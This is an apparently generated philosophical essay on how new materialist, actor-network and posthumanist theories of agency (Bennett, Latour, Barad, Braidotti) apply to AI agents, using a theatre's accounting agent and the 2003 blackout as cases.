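# New materialist and posthumanist theories of agency and the case of AI agents

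## The dispute and the terms it uses

New materialism and posthumanism are overlapping families of theory in philosophy and the social sciences. Their proponents hold that agency, the capacity to act, is not unique to humans and belongs to groupings of people, things and forces more than to any one member. The most frequently mentioned are Jane Bennett, Karen Barad and Rosi Braidotti. Part of their vocabulary comes from actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed from the late 1970s onwards in studies of scientists and engineers. All these theorists want to get beyond constructivism, the view that the social groups who design, interpret and use a technology determine what it is and what it does.

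The standard examples in this literature are mostly things without aims, such as storms, metals and speed bumps. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, is a harder case because it seems to have aims. Whether the theories can account for it depends a lot on what we mean by "agency", which has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Constructivism and the bicycle

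The standard version of constructivism about machines is the social construction of technology, or SCOT. Pinch and Bijker (1984) set it out in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* by adapting a rule from the sociology of science. David Bloor had asked sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, whether the beliefs were about X-rays, which exist, or N-rays, which do not. Pinch and Bijker wanted the same kinds of cause to explain why some machines caught on and others did not.

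Pinch and Bijker's main case is the bicycle. Its history becomes a straight line of improvements when it is told backwards from the design that won. In that version, the safety models of 1878 to 1885 (the Xtraordinary, the Facile, the Club Safety) appear as amusing curiosities beside the high-wheeled "Ordinary", or penny-farthing. Pinch and Bijker point out that some of those models went into commercial production, while Lawson's Bicyclette, an important step in the straight-line version, failed commercially.

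They explain why some variants died out and others survived by asking who had a problem with which machine. A "relevant social group" is any set of people, organised or not, who attach the same meanings to an artefact, and something counts as a problem only if such a group has it. Women cyclists were one group. In 1885 a magazine advised a young lady that riding was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Anti-cyclists were also a relevant group because the bicycle had a meaning for them, and they objected to it strongly enough to throw stones and push sticks into the wheels. SCOT's term for this range of meanings is "interpretative flexibility".

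The quarrel ends when the groups stop seeing a problem, even if the problem remains. Pinch and Bijker call this closure. The makers of the Facile bicycle, for example, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers at the time knew that the machine's height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. The dispute over the air tyre ended differently. Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at its looks. Then a racing bicycle fitted with air tyres outpaced every rival, and soon no serious racer would ride anything else. On this account, the tyre's meaning had changed for the cyclists and the public, who now saw it as a way to go fast. Pinch and Bijker add that this outcome was not necessary, because people could have said that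 speed is not what matters in a bicycle, or that a race track is a poor test of it.

In this story, the groups have the agency. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, call the groups "the agents" and say that design stops when the groups accept that the machine works for them, not when it works in some objective sense. Klein and Kleinman object that SCOT treats the groups as equals and neglects power, so a group shut out of the design process may never appear in the analysis. Their objection concerns which humans count, but the tyre example also raises the question of whether objects can act. The laughter at the track stopped because the tyre was faster, and that looks like something the tyre did.

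### Actants and the sleeping policeman

Actor-network theory began on the constructivist side, and Lezaun (2017), in *Actor-Network Theory*, traces its break with constructivism through a change of subtitle. In 1979 Latour and Steve Woolgar published *Laboratory Life*, a close study of scientists at the Salk Institute in California, with the subtitle "The Social Construction of Scientific Facts". They dropped "social" from the second edition in 1986, arguing that a word that applies to everything no longer means anything. In the same year Callon published his account of marine biologists who wanted to introduce scallop harvesting on the coast of Brittany. He described the larvae, currents and parasites in the same terms as the biologists' dissenting colleagues, as parties the researchers had to negotiate with. Callon and Latour extended Bloor's symmetry from true and false beliefs to humans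 and nonhumans, and refused to sort the two in advance. They argued that society could not explain facts and machines, because facts and machines are major components of society, which itself needed explaining.

Actor-network theorists call whatever acts an "actant", a term they borrowed from A. J. Greimas's theory of narrative. Latour (1997), in *On actor-network theory*, defines an actant as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others". He stresses that the term implies no human motive and that anything can be an actant. A glossary on the website Nivel quotes his shorter test from 2005, under which any thing that modifies a state of affairs "by making a difference" is an actor.

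The speed bump is an everyday example of what Latour calls delegation. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), he describes a university that wants drivers on campus to slow down. After trying signs and warnings, its engineers install a concrete speed bump, which the French call a sleeping policeman. Drivers now slow down to protect their suspension rather than the students, but the chancellor is satisfied as long as they slow down. Enforcement continues day and night, although the engineers have left and no police officer was ever there.

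Latour denies that the speed bump merely carries out the engineers' will, because building the rule into concrete changes its aim. The university had a moral reason for wanting drivers to slow down, and drivers now have a selfish one. One could add that the bump also slows ambulances, which nobody wanted. Latour also denies that brute matter acts alone, since the bump exists only because of engineers, a chancellor and lawmakers. He attributes the action to the whole association of people and things, just as he writes that "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly".

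In a 1992 critique, which Lezaun recounts, the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Steve Yearley objected to granting agency to things. They argued that an analyst who wants to report what the scallops did must rely on the methods of the scientists who study scallops, and in practice on the scientists who won the argument. Sociologists would then depend again on the experts whose authority they had set out to examine. This seems right as a criticism of histories of science, but it has less force against the speed bump example, because anyone can observe a speed bump's effect.

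In 1997 Latour compared his theory to cartography, a way of recording a coast that does not determine its shape. New materialists go further and make a claim about matter itself. A 2018 entry on agency on the website Critical Posthumanism quotes Bennett, who describes storms and metals as "quasi agents" with tendencies of their own. In her account, they have their effects in ad hoc groupings that she calls assemblages. New materialists reject the clockwork picture of nature, which the historian Jessica Riskin, also quoted in the entry, traces to seventeenth-century science. That picture left no purpose, sentience or agency in nature, so constructivists had to look for agency among people.

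### Braidotti's posthumanism

Braidotti has the same target but starts from the concept of the human. Braidotti (2019) describes the present as the convergence of two critiques. One is of the humanist ideal of "Man" as the measure of all things, and the other, which she calls post-anthropocentrism, is of the ranking that puts humans above other species. Many people accept only one of these critiques. In *The Transversal Post Humanities in the 21st Century*, she cites Michel Foucault as an anti-humanist who remained perfectly human-centred, and Peter Singer and Martha Nussbaum as critics of human-centredness who reintroduce humanist values. She wants to give up both humanism and human-centredness. Her metaphysics comes from Spinoza. In *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities*, Braidotti (2018) assumes a single "intelligent and self-organizing matter" that includes human knowers,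 whom she understands through their relations.

Transhumanism, unlike posthumanism, is the project of enhancing human bodies and minds through technology. The two are easily confused because transhumanists also speak of the posthuman, by which they mean the improved successor to humans they hope for. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) distinguishes posthumanism, which is a discourse, from the posthuman, which is a figure. A transhumanist can look forward to the posthuman while keeping every humanist assumption about reason and mastery. Braidotti's posthumanism criticizes those assumptions, and its criticism doesn't depend on anyone ever creating an enhanced human.

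### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a trained model run in a loop with tools, and often with memory. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. On its own, the model takes in one text, produces another and stops. The rest of the agent, including the loop, the tools and any memory, is ordinary software.

Suppose the manager of a small theatre asks an agent to find out why the theatre paid its lighting supplier twice in March, and to draft a letter asking for the money back. The surrounding program combines this request with the standing instructions of the company that built the agent and a list of available tools (search the mailbox, open a file, save a note), then passes the combined text to the model. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a mailbox search for the supplier's invoices. The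 program runs the search, adds the results to the text and passes it all back to the model, which completes one turn of the loop.

On the next turn, the output is a request to open the payments spreadsheet. The file is locked, so the program returns an error. The next output is a request for the bank's confirmation emails, which show two payments against one invoice number. The text is now getting long, and a model can process only a limited amount at once, so the next output is a short note with the dates and the amount. The program stores the note and can put it back into the text later, even the following week; "memory" need not mean anything more than this. A few turns later, the output is a draft letter. The standing instructions forbid sending mail without approval, so the loop stops until the manager has read it.

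Nobody planned the detour through the bank's emails. Neither the manager nor the company's engineers knew that the spreadsheet was locked, and the surrounding program has no rule for that case. It is less clear what took the detour. The model did not change during the task, the request came from the manager, the company set the limits, and the emails were on someone else's server. The word "agent" could refer to the model alone, the model with its loop and tools, or the whole arrangement including the manager, and the choice affects most of what the theories can offer.

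### Three senses of agency

Agency in the first sense means making a difference to what happens. Latour's actants have this kind of agency, and the political theorist Diana Coole means much the same by "agentic capacity". The second sense is pursuing a goal, which a system does if it would change its means to reach the same end when circumstances changed. The third is being answerable for an act, so that others can rightly demand an account of it, or blame or punish the agent for it.

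A storm has agency only in the first sense. It can flatten a town, and it has what Bennett calls a trajectory, a direction of movement that need not have a goal. If a mountain range breaks up the storm, no part of it will change course in order to reach the town.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a little agency in the second sense. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer until the window is shut, which keeps the room near 20. But the thermostat can only switch the boiler on and off, so if the boiler fails, it just keeps signalling for heat. One may call that a minimal goal or no goal at all, but nobody holds the thermostat responsible for a cold room in either case.

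A company has all three. It changes suppliers when one fails and moves a factory when costs rise, and courts can fine it. Latour would go further, since he holds that purposeful action is a property of institutions, not of objects or humans alone. A company can also be answerable for something that wasn't part of pursuing a goal, as when a court holds it liable for a chemical leak that nobody in it intended and that served none of its ends.

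The theatre's AI agent makes a difference, since a letter now exists that didn't before. It also pursued a goal, at least for the length of the task. When the spreadsheet was locked, it kept searching by other means, which is much more than the thermostat can do. But the agent isn't answerable for the result. If the letter accuses the wrong supplier, the supplier will take it up with the theatre, and the theatre perhaps with the company that sold the agent. So unlike either the storm or the company, the agent pursues goals of some kind without being answerable for what it does.

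It is easy to slide from one sense to the next, as Latour does in the speed-bump chapter. He argues there that a gunman and his gun together make a new actor, whose aim may differ from what the man first wanted. So far he needs only the first sense for the gun. He then allows that nonhumans can have goals, "or functions, as engineers prefer to say", and concludes that the various actants must share responsibility for the killing. But a gun that jams does not look for another way to kill, and one can accept that it makes a difference without granting it a goal or a share of the blame. Many new materialists are more careful about blame. The entry in Critical Posthumanism quotes Samantha Frost, who holds that rethinking agency does not absolve humans of the environmental crises they have caused.

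Many arguments about the risks of AI depend on a demanding form of the second sense, in which a single system pursues a goal across many contexts and may seek resources, abilities or control over others as a means to it. The theatre's agent, by contrast, pursued one goal in one mailbox for a few minutes. The two questions here are whether new materialist and posthumanist theories describe AI agents better than constructivism does, and whether theories that place agency in groupings can represent the kind of single system in these risk arguments at all.

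## Jane Bennett on the agency of assemblages

Jane Bennett, a political theorist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote one of the best-known new materialist accounts of how groupings act. In *Vibrant Matter*, Bennett (2010) asks how politics would change if people stopped thinking of matter as passive stuff that only humans put to use. She suspects that this view feeds wasteful consumption. She borrows the word "actant" from Latour, and in her first chapter she looks for the power of single things, among them a glove, a dead rat and a bottle cap in a Baltimore gutter. But she worries that this approach makes agency look like a property of separate items, because she thinks an actant "never really acts alone". In the second chapter, "The Agency of Assemblages", she tries to say what acts instead, mainly through the case of a power cut that affected 50 million people.

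### Striving bodies and ad hoc groupings

Bennett starts from Spinoza's idea of *conatus*, the striving of each thing to persevere in its own being as far as it can. In a falling stone, conatus is simply a tendency to keep moving. But a complex body lasts only as long as its parts keep a particular relation of movement and rest, and other bodies are always disturbing that relation. To persist, it has to seek new encounters that make up for the disturbance, as a person who has been sweating has to find water.

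Spinoza's bodies are also "affective": each acts on others and is open to their action. The more kinds of body it can join with, the more it can do. Bennett concludes that bodies gain power in groupings of unlike things, so the ability to produce effects is spread across the grouping rather than located in a human body or a human collective. She applies this to her own book, writing that its sentences came from her memories and intentions, but also from her intestinal bacteria, her eyeglasses, her blood sugar, a plastic keyboard and birdsong from an open window.

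Bennett takes the term "assemblage" for such groupings from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage is an ad hoc grouping of diverse elements that functions even though some of the forces within it work against it. Power is distributed unevenly across it, since some points carry more traffic than others. It has a history and a finite life span. Bennett writes that an assemblage has no central head, by which she means that no member can consistently determine its direction or effects. Those effects are emergent, meaning that they differ from the sum of what each member could do alone.

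It follows, she thinks, that an event like the blackout has no single doer behind it, only a doing by the whole assemblage. This is a stronger claim than saying that many factors contributed. Social scientists who speak of "structures" already allow that laws, habits and surroundings affect what people achieve, but they treat structures only as obstacles or background to human choices. Diana Coole, whose "agentic capacities" range from bodily processes to social institutions, also limits agency to human powers. Bennett wants to count electricity, trees and fire as active members of an assemblage too.

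### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 the power grid failed across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. More than a hundred power plants shut down, including 22 nuclear reactors. Bennett counts coal, sweat, computer programs, profit motives, legislation and wire among the grid's members, and she closely follows electricity itself and the regulator of the electricity trade.

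Current and voltage in an alternating-current grid rise and fall in waves. When the waves are in step, the grid delivers active power, which runs lamps and hair dryers. The motors in refrigerators and air conditioners also need reactive power, which arises when the waves are out of step. (If the waves are an angle φ apart, active power is proportional to cos φ and reactive power to sin φ.) Reactive power does no work on average, since the energy only moves back and forth, but it sustains the voltage. Without enough voltage, the supply of active power fails too.

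Reactive power dissipates over distance, so plants should generate it near the customers who need it, but a plant that generates more of it has less power to sell. This mattered after the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which separated the generation of electricity from its distribution and let companies buy power in one region and sell it in another. Long-distance trade put heavier loads on transmission lines, which consume more reactive power when heavily loaded. Plants earned no money by producing the extra reactive power, and transmission companies could not compel them to produce it. Bennett calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which users each act rationally but together exhaust a resource they all depend on.

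On the day of the blackout, several generators in Ohio and Michigan disconnected from the grid for initially unrelated reasons. This changed the flow of current over the transmission lines. A brush fire burnt one line, other lines touched trees, and the remaining lines became overloaded. Automatic protection also disconnects power plants when, for instance, the voltage drops too low to run their own fans and pumps. Each plant that disconnected put more strain on the rest. Twenty generators along Lake Erie dropped out in a single minute.

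When the transmission lines along the southern shore of the lake disconnected, the power that had been flowing there reversed direction and ran counterclockwise around the lake, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. Bennett emphasizes this loop and writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". This claim is hard to defend, because current divides among the available paths according to how much each one impedes it, and an engineer who knows the state of the network can calculate where it will go when a line disconnects. The loop surprised people who expected power to follow the route in a contract.

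Bennett refuses to name any one of these things as the cause. If the grid had been lightly loaded, a brush fire might have disabled only one line, and without the fire the strained grid might have run for another month. She admits that she would enjoy blaming deregulation and corporate greed, but she thinks she can honestly say only that corporations are one of the places where reform could start.

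The official investigators were less reserved. Bennett's notes cite the timeline they issued in September 2003, but they published their conclusions the following April. In the covering letter to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*, they wrote that the blackout "could have been prevented". The report identified four groups of causes: inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its state on the day, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the reliability coordinators.

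These conclusions support Bennett up to a point. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists several causes, including a lack of reactive power. But all four groups of causes are things that people failed to do. For example, trees grew into the lines, but it was somebody's job to trim them. The investigators also found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). A failure that keeps recurring for the same reasons isn't much of a surprise, which counts against Bennett's use of Latour's phrase "the slight surprise of action". The phrase refers to effects that arise only in the doing and do not depend on the aims or character of anyone or anything involved.

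The deregulated energy market takes up a good part of Bennett's account, so the media theorist Cubitt (2010) is unfair to accuse her of leaving it out, but his comparison with California is useful. Citing the campaign group Public Citizen, he writes that the state had only one serious rolling blackout before it deregulated its market, and 38 between deregulation and June 2001, when it regulated the market again. The rules changed while the physics of electricity stayed the same, though other things may have changed in those months too. Comparisons like this are how one would find out which member of an assemblage made the most difference. Bennett accepts that power is uneven across an assemblage, but she offers no method for finding where most of it lies.

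### Efficacy, trajectory and causality

Bennett thinks "agency" covers a cluster of related ideas, and she discusses efficacy, trajectory and causality in turn. Efficacy is the capacity to make something new appear or occur. Traditionally, philosophers traced the new thing back to somebody's plan. Bennett accepts that people have intentions but thinks these determine outcomes less than we suppose. She compares an intention to a pebble thrown into a pond, where its ripples merge with others. The 1992 Act fits the comparison well, since its supporters wanted a continental energy market and got a shortage of reactive power along with it.

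The blackout is a favourable case for Bennett, though, because nobody intended it. The repairs would have been a harder case. A crew that has to restore power to a hospital will try a second line if the first is damaged, and bring in a generator if both are. Knowing what the crew intends is therefore more useful for predicting the outcome than knowing the condition of either line.

Bennett defines trajectory as a "directionality or movement away from somewhere", even when its destination is obscure or absent. Moral philosophers usually explain direction by purpose, and purpose by a mind that can choose. Bennett wants to explain direction without purpose or a mind, and she draws on what the French philosopher Jacques Derrida called "messianicity". Derrida held that things appear to us only because they seem to promise something fuller that is still to come. The promise never specifies what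 will come, and nothing ever fulfils it. One can therefore be drawn towards the future without having a destination, and Bennett uses this idea to attribute a drive to assemblages "without insinuating intentionality or purposiveness".

Derrida's model fits badly because it describes how things appear to someone who waits, and a power grid doesn't wait. Bennett also draws on the Chinese notion of *shi*, the potential that lies in how things are arranged, which fits better. The word comes from military strategy, where a good general reads the *shi* of a configuration of moods, winds, historical trends and weapons, and then uses it. A heavily loaded grid tends to fail, as a boulder on a slope tends to roll, without anyone having to intend it.

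But the general has an aim. He uses the tendency of the situation in order to win, and he would use a different one if the wind changed. Bennett compares human effort within an assemblage to riding a bicycle on a gravel road. The cyclist is only one actant in a moving whole, but she can throw her weight to one side, and she too presumably wants to get somewhere. Even Spinoza's complex body changes its means to reach the same end, since it seeks whatever will restore the relation between its parts. Bennett therefore leaves purpose out of her definition of trajectory, but her examples include it. Whether a trajectory could take the place of a goal is a separate question.

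Bennett admits that causality is perhaps the vaguest of the three notions. She contrasts efficient causality, in which one thing pushes the next like billiard balls, with what the political theorist William Connolly calls emergent causality. In emergent causality, the character of the initial activity can't be known in detail until its effects appear at another level. Those effects become part of how that level is organised, so cause and effect are no longer fully distinct, and feedback between the levels produces the result. The cascade of 2003 shows this feedback, because strain on the grid caused each plant to disconnect, which then added to the strain.

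Bennett finds a similar idea in Hannah Arendt's work on totalitarianism. Arendt thought that the elements of totalitarianism did not cause it in the ordinary sense. They became its origins only once they had "crystallized" into a definite form, and only then could a historian trace them backwards. Arendt gives human intentions the decisive role in setting off this crystallization, whereas Bennett holds that anything might set it off, including a sound or a shoe. The two positions are partly compatible, since intentions could usually start such events without being the only things that can.

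### Why call it agency?

One can accept this account of the blackout and still doubt that "agency" is the right word for it. Ivakhiv (2010), in *vibrant food & energy matters*, likes the idea of distributed agency but found that the chapter illustrated Bennett's thesis without necessarily advancing it. Bennett directly defends the word in one paragraph, which contains two arguments.

One of Bennett's arguments is that no one really knows what human agency is or how it operates, so we can't be so sure that the processes by which nonhumans have effects are different in kind. This is a fair warning against certainty, but people can often tell two things apart without knowing how either works. Nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics take away consciousness, yet anaesthetists can usually tell whether a patient is awake. Similarly, we can see that a person may act differently when given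 a reason to, and that a brush fire does not. The same ignorance would also keep us from being sure that human and nonhuman processes are alike, so the argument doesn't support the claim that matter has agency.

Bennett also accepts that humans differ from nonhumans in being able to experience themselves as forming intentions and to reflect on what they do. Following the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she adds that this capacity may have begun with stone tools, which reminded their makers of past needs. If so, tools helped to produce reflection, but it doesn't follow that tools reflect. The argument from ignorance has more force when the nonhuman is an AI agent. An AI agent does change course when someone gives it a reason, and nobody fully understands how the trained model at its centre produces the change.

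Bennett's other argument for the word "agency" concerns its effect on readers. She considers saying, more modestly, that assemblages "self-organize" or "participate" in effects, but prefers "agency" because it more strongly counters human exceptionalism, the habit of understating how far people share their powers with animals, artefacts and natural forces. This reason for using the word would hold equally well even if assemblages had no agency. She is open about wanting to shape perception. In a 2024 interview with Simonini, in *On the Vitality of All Things*, she describes her philosophy as, among other things, "a filter for perception" that marks some happenings as notable and not others.

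Whether the filter has good effects is an empirical question. *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Back to the Things Themselves* (Goble, 2017) points out that people who come to see themselves as matter among other matter will not necessarily consume less, and that Bennett never explains how this change in outlook would reduce consumption. The word "agency" may also lose its meaning if it is applied to more and more things, as Latour and Woolgar thought "social" had.

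### The objection that agency becomes causation

Bennett admits in her preface that she stretches concepts such as agency "sometimes to the breaking point", and it is easy to argue that she has broken this one. For her, as for Latour, an actant is whatever makes a difference to what happens, which is also a fair definition of a cause. If "cause" replaced "actant" throughout her account of the blackout, the account would still include the shortage of reactive power, the burnt line and the loop round the lake. In Goble's summary, Bennett speaks of the "quasi-agency" of things where a mechanist speaks of chance. If that is the only difference, Bennett and the mechanist agree about what happens and disagree about what to call it. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles has a related complaint, because she wants to distinguish systems that interpret information from forces that do not.

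In an interview conducted before the book came out, published as *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties*, Khan (2013) asked Bennett whether she distinguished between humans and nonhumans in their capacity for agency. Bennett replied that a person and a stone do differ, but that neither has real agency alone. A single force can be an actant, but an agent is a more complex formation of many actants, always both human and nonhuman. She also told Khan that the agency of assemblages is not the strong kind that people traditionally attribute to humans or God, and that her point is pragmatic. She thinks politics can influence material arrangements and the patterns they reproduce more than it can influence a "moral subject", so she is slow to blame individuals.

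The reply resolves the problem of the agentic stone, but a similar problem arises for assemblages. Every event has many causes, so if any grouping of causes that produces an effect counts as an agent, "agent" just means "complex cause". To avoid this, Bennett would have to say which groupings qualify. She suggests an answer when she tells Khan that we should ask how an assemblage holds itself together, endures and feeds itself. A grouping that maintains itself does more than cause things. The grid before the blackout would pass that test to some degree, because its crews and circuit breakers helped keep it running.

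Bennett also calls the litter in the Baltimore gutter an assemblage, but it would fail that test, since a glove, some pollen, a rat, a cap and a stick do nothing to stay together. In the same chapter she writes that "actant" is a substitute for what other vocabularies call an agent, which erases the distinction she drew for Khan. The objection therefore seems right about the book as it stands. Bennett establishes that things have agency in the sense of making a difference to what happens, and that they rarely make a difference on their own.

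### An AI agent's errand in Bennett's terms

The theatre's AI agent, which had to find out why the theatre paid its lighting supplier twice, can easily be redescribed as part of an assemblage. The letter asking for the money back came from the manager's request, the trained model, the program that runs the loop, the standing instructions, the bank's emails, the electricity in a distant data centre, and a spreadsheet that somebody may have locked by leaving it open at home. The lock was an actant because it redirected the search. So was the limit on how much text the model can process, which made a note necessary. No single member produced the letter, and it may slightly surprise the manager.

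This description includes causes that we miss when we talk only about what "the AI" did. If the bank had sent its confirmations as blurred scans, the same model might have produced a letter with the wrong amount. If the standing instructions had allowed the agent to send mail without approval, a wrong letter would have reached the supplier before anyone at the theatre had read it. A manager who wants fewer wrong letters could therefore change the documents the agent receives or its standing instructions, as well as replace the model.

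The description leaves out why each step followed the last. When the spreadsheet was locked, the agent searched the bank's emails instead, and when the lines south of Lake Erie disconnected, the power moved to the north side of the lake. In Bennett's vocabulary, an actant met an obstacle and changed path in both cases. But the current followed the paths that impeded it least, and it would have done so even if that had burnt out every line on the way. The agent, by contrast, requested documents that could show what the spreadsheet would have shown. If the emails had been missing, it would probably have looked for the two payments somewhere else.

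By Bennett's definition, no member of an assemblage consistently determines where the whole is going, but one would want to find out whether this is true of the theatre's errand. One could test it with a comparison like Cubitt's with California. This would mean giving the same model and loop the same request with a different mailbox, bank and locked file, and seeing whether the result was still a letter asking for the money back.

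## Karen Barad on agency as relation, and where an AI agent begins and ends

Bennett largely takes for granted the separate members of her assemblages, such as power plants, trees, an electric current and a law. Karen Barad, a feminist theorist who trained as a physicist, asks how things come to be separate. Barad's theory, agential realism, holds that relations come first and that things become distinct within them. Barad set it out in *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003) and expanded it in a book, *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007).

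Where an agent begins and ends is a practical question for AI agents, though it can seem idle for a power grid, since people mostly agree on where a power plant stops. The theatre's manager sees one assistant with one name, but *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) lists the parts such a name may cover, including model weights, retrieved memories, standing instructions, safety filters, search tools and several separate calls to a model. The paper argues that conversational interfaces "impose singularity before metaphysics has earned it".

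### Bohr's apparatus and the two slits

Barad starts from the quantum physicist Niels Bohr, who held that a concept such as position has meaning only within a physical arrangement that can measure it. Measuring position takes an apparatus with fixed parts, such as a ruler nailed to a table, while measuring momentum takes movable parts. The two arrangements can't be combined, so a particle can't have a definite position and a definite momentum at the same time. On this reading, a measurement describes the object and the apparatus taken as one, which Bohr called the phenomenon.

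Barad's example is light passing through two narrow slits. It forms bright and dark stripes on a screen, as overlapping waves would. But light also arrives in single units, photons, and one would expect each photon to go through one slit or the other. If an experimenter adds a device that records which slit each photon takes, the stripes disappear. Barad follows Bohr in taking "wave" to describe light together with the plain slits, and "particle" to describe light together with the slits and the device. On this view, light is neither a wave nor a particle apart from the apparatus.

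We can calculate how much the device weakens the stripes. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the contributions from the two slits at some point on the screen. The chance that a photon lands there is proportional to |ψ₁ + ψ₂|², which equals |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² plus a cross term, 2 Re(ψ₁\*ψ₂). The cross term is positive at some points and negative at others, which produces the stripes. The device multiplies the product ψ₁\*ψ₂ by the overlap between its two possible states. The overlap is 1 if the states are identical, and so carry no information about the slit, and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. The stripes fade gradually as the overlap falls from 1 to 0, whether or not anyone reads the device's record.

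Barad generalises the case with the term "intra-action", a relation within which things become distinct, whereas "interaction" suggests two things that exist beforehand and then meet. Speed and Disley, who apply intra-action to data-driven systems, say that relations come before "relata", the things related. An "agential cut" draws a boundary between the measured object and the instrument within a particular arrangement. Each version of the two-slit apparatus makes a different cut. The cut also determines what counts as cause and effect, because the object leaves a mark on the instrument, such as a spot on the screen. Barad defines objectivity as being accountable to such marks, so results are not a matter of opinion even though the boundary wasn't fixed in advance.

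Things can't bring agency to a relation if they don't exist before it. Barad therefore calls agency "an enactment, not something that someone or something has". Agency consists in changes to the arrangements themselves, which open some possibilities and exclude others. On this view, asking whether the manager or the program has the agency is like asking whether the stripes belong to the light or to the slits. Barad separates agency from intention, so this kind of agency is closest to making a difference to what happens. But Barad also thinks it brings a responsibility to contest what a boundary excludes.

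### What the experiment supports outside physics

Physicists agree that the stripes depend on the whole arrangement, but they disagree about whether particles lack definite properties before measurement. Electrons make the same stripes as light. In a theory that David Bohm published in 1952, each electron goes through one slit while a guiding wave goes through both. His theory predicts the same stripes, and also predicts that they disappear when a device records the path. The experiment is therefore consistent with Bohr's reading but does not prove it.

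Extending the argument from light to people and machines is a bigger step. Barad insists that it isn't an analogy, because nothing in Bohr's reasoning confines it to laboratories and stopping there would be an arbitrary restriction that puts humans at the centre. Quantum mechanics does apply outside laboratories, but it also predicts how large its effects should be. Air molecules and stray light constantly record the position of anything as big as a ticket machine, so the cross term is effectively zero. And no cross term could settle whether a notes file belongs to an AI agent or to its surroundings.

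A pattern of reasoning does carry over, namely that some questions about what a thing is have no answer until one specifies an arrangement. Whether this is true of questions about AI agents depends on facts about those agents.

### Counting the agents at the theatre

Suppose the theatre now runs two copies of one model. The box-office copy has instructions to fill seats, and the accounts copy has instructions to keep the average ticket price above £20. Both read and write the same notes file. On Monday afternoon the box-office copy halves the price of Thursday's matinee and notes the change. That night the accounts copy reads the note, restores the price and adds its own note. On Tuesday the box-office copy starts afresh, reads both notes and halves the price again, and that night the accounts copy restores it.

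How many agents have been at work depends on what one counts as an agent. One candidate is the persona, the character that a model adopts. Shanahan (2025) writes that models can take on "an endless variety of personas", but Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, use the word only for stable characters that one can recognise again, above all the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be.

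| Candidate | What the agent would be | Agents by Wednesday morning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training fixed, which both copies share | One, with two opposed aims |
| Running instance | The model at work on a single run | Four |
| Persona | The trained character | One if the character spans runs, four if each run has its own |
| Model with tools and memory | The model plus whatever it works with | Two if instructions divide them, one if the shared file unites them |
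| Group of copies | Both copies and their file | One, which can't settle on a price |

Each way of counting is useful for something. One needs the accounts copy's instructions to predict what it will do about the next discount. If both copies read 06/11 as 11 June when the theatre means 6 November, the fault is probably in their shared weights, and new instructions for one office won't fix the other's copy. One has to look at both copies together to predict that the price will keep changing, because neither would have reversed it every day on its own.

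Barad's vocabulary fits some of these boundaries better than others. If the booking system gives each copy its own login, the log will show two users in a dispute. With a single login, it would show one user who keeps changing their mind. This resembles an agential cut, since a physical arrangement separates the copies and leaves marks that anyone can check. But the copies would behave the same way with one login or two, and their instructions differed before anyone looked at the log.

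Unlike the login, which only sorts the agents, the notes file helps to make them what they are. If the manager gave each copy its own file, the box-office copy would no longer learn why its discount had vanished, and it might report a fault instead of halving the price again. Moving this boundary changes what the copies do, much as the device at the slits changes the pattern.

### What a user talks to

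Ordinary chatbots also raise this question for philosophers of mind. David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new entity, often conscious and usually with a name, has emerged from their long conversations with a language model (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Chalmers calls the entity "Aura", and in a 2025 paper he asks what these people are talking to.

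He avoids deciding whether it has a mind. In his terms, a system has a "quasi-belief" if one can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, and quasi-desires work the same way. He admits that these are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of a flat. This leaves open which entity has them. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he requires that the entity really process the inputs and outputs, last through the conversation, actually have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, have coherent ones, and be a single system.

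The weights are a poor candidate by this test, because they are an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and produces very different behaviour in different ones. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents although many machines implement it.

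But providers sometimes switch models mid-conversation. So Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, settles on virtual entities tied to a thread of memory. A thread is a series of instances, each of which inherits the conversation so far from the one before. By this definition the theatre's four runs are four threads, since each inherits only a few notes, not the previous conversation.

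The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. As Beckmann and Butlin recount his argument, only the transcript and a similarity of weights link one step of a conversation to the next. That is too little to make a lasting subject, so he calls the lasting partner in the conversation an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin answer that as a model processes each token (a word or part of one), it stores internal states that later steps use. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of the information these links carry looks like a plan. When researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line.

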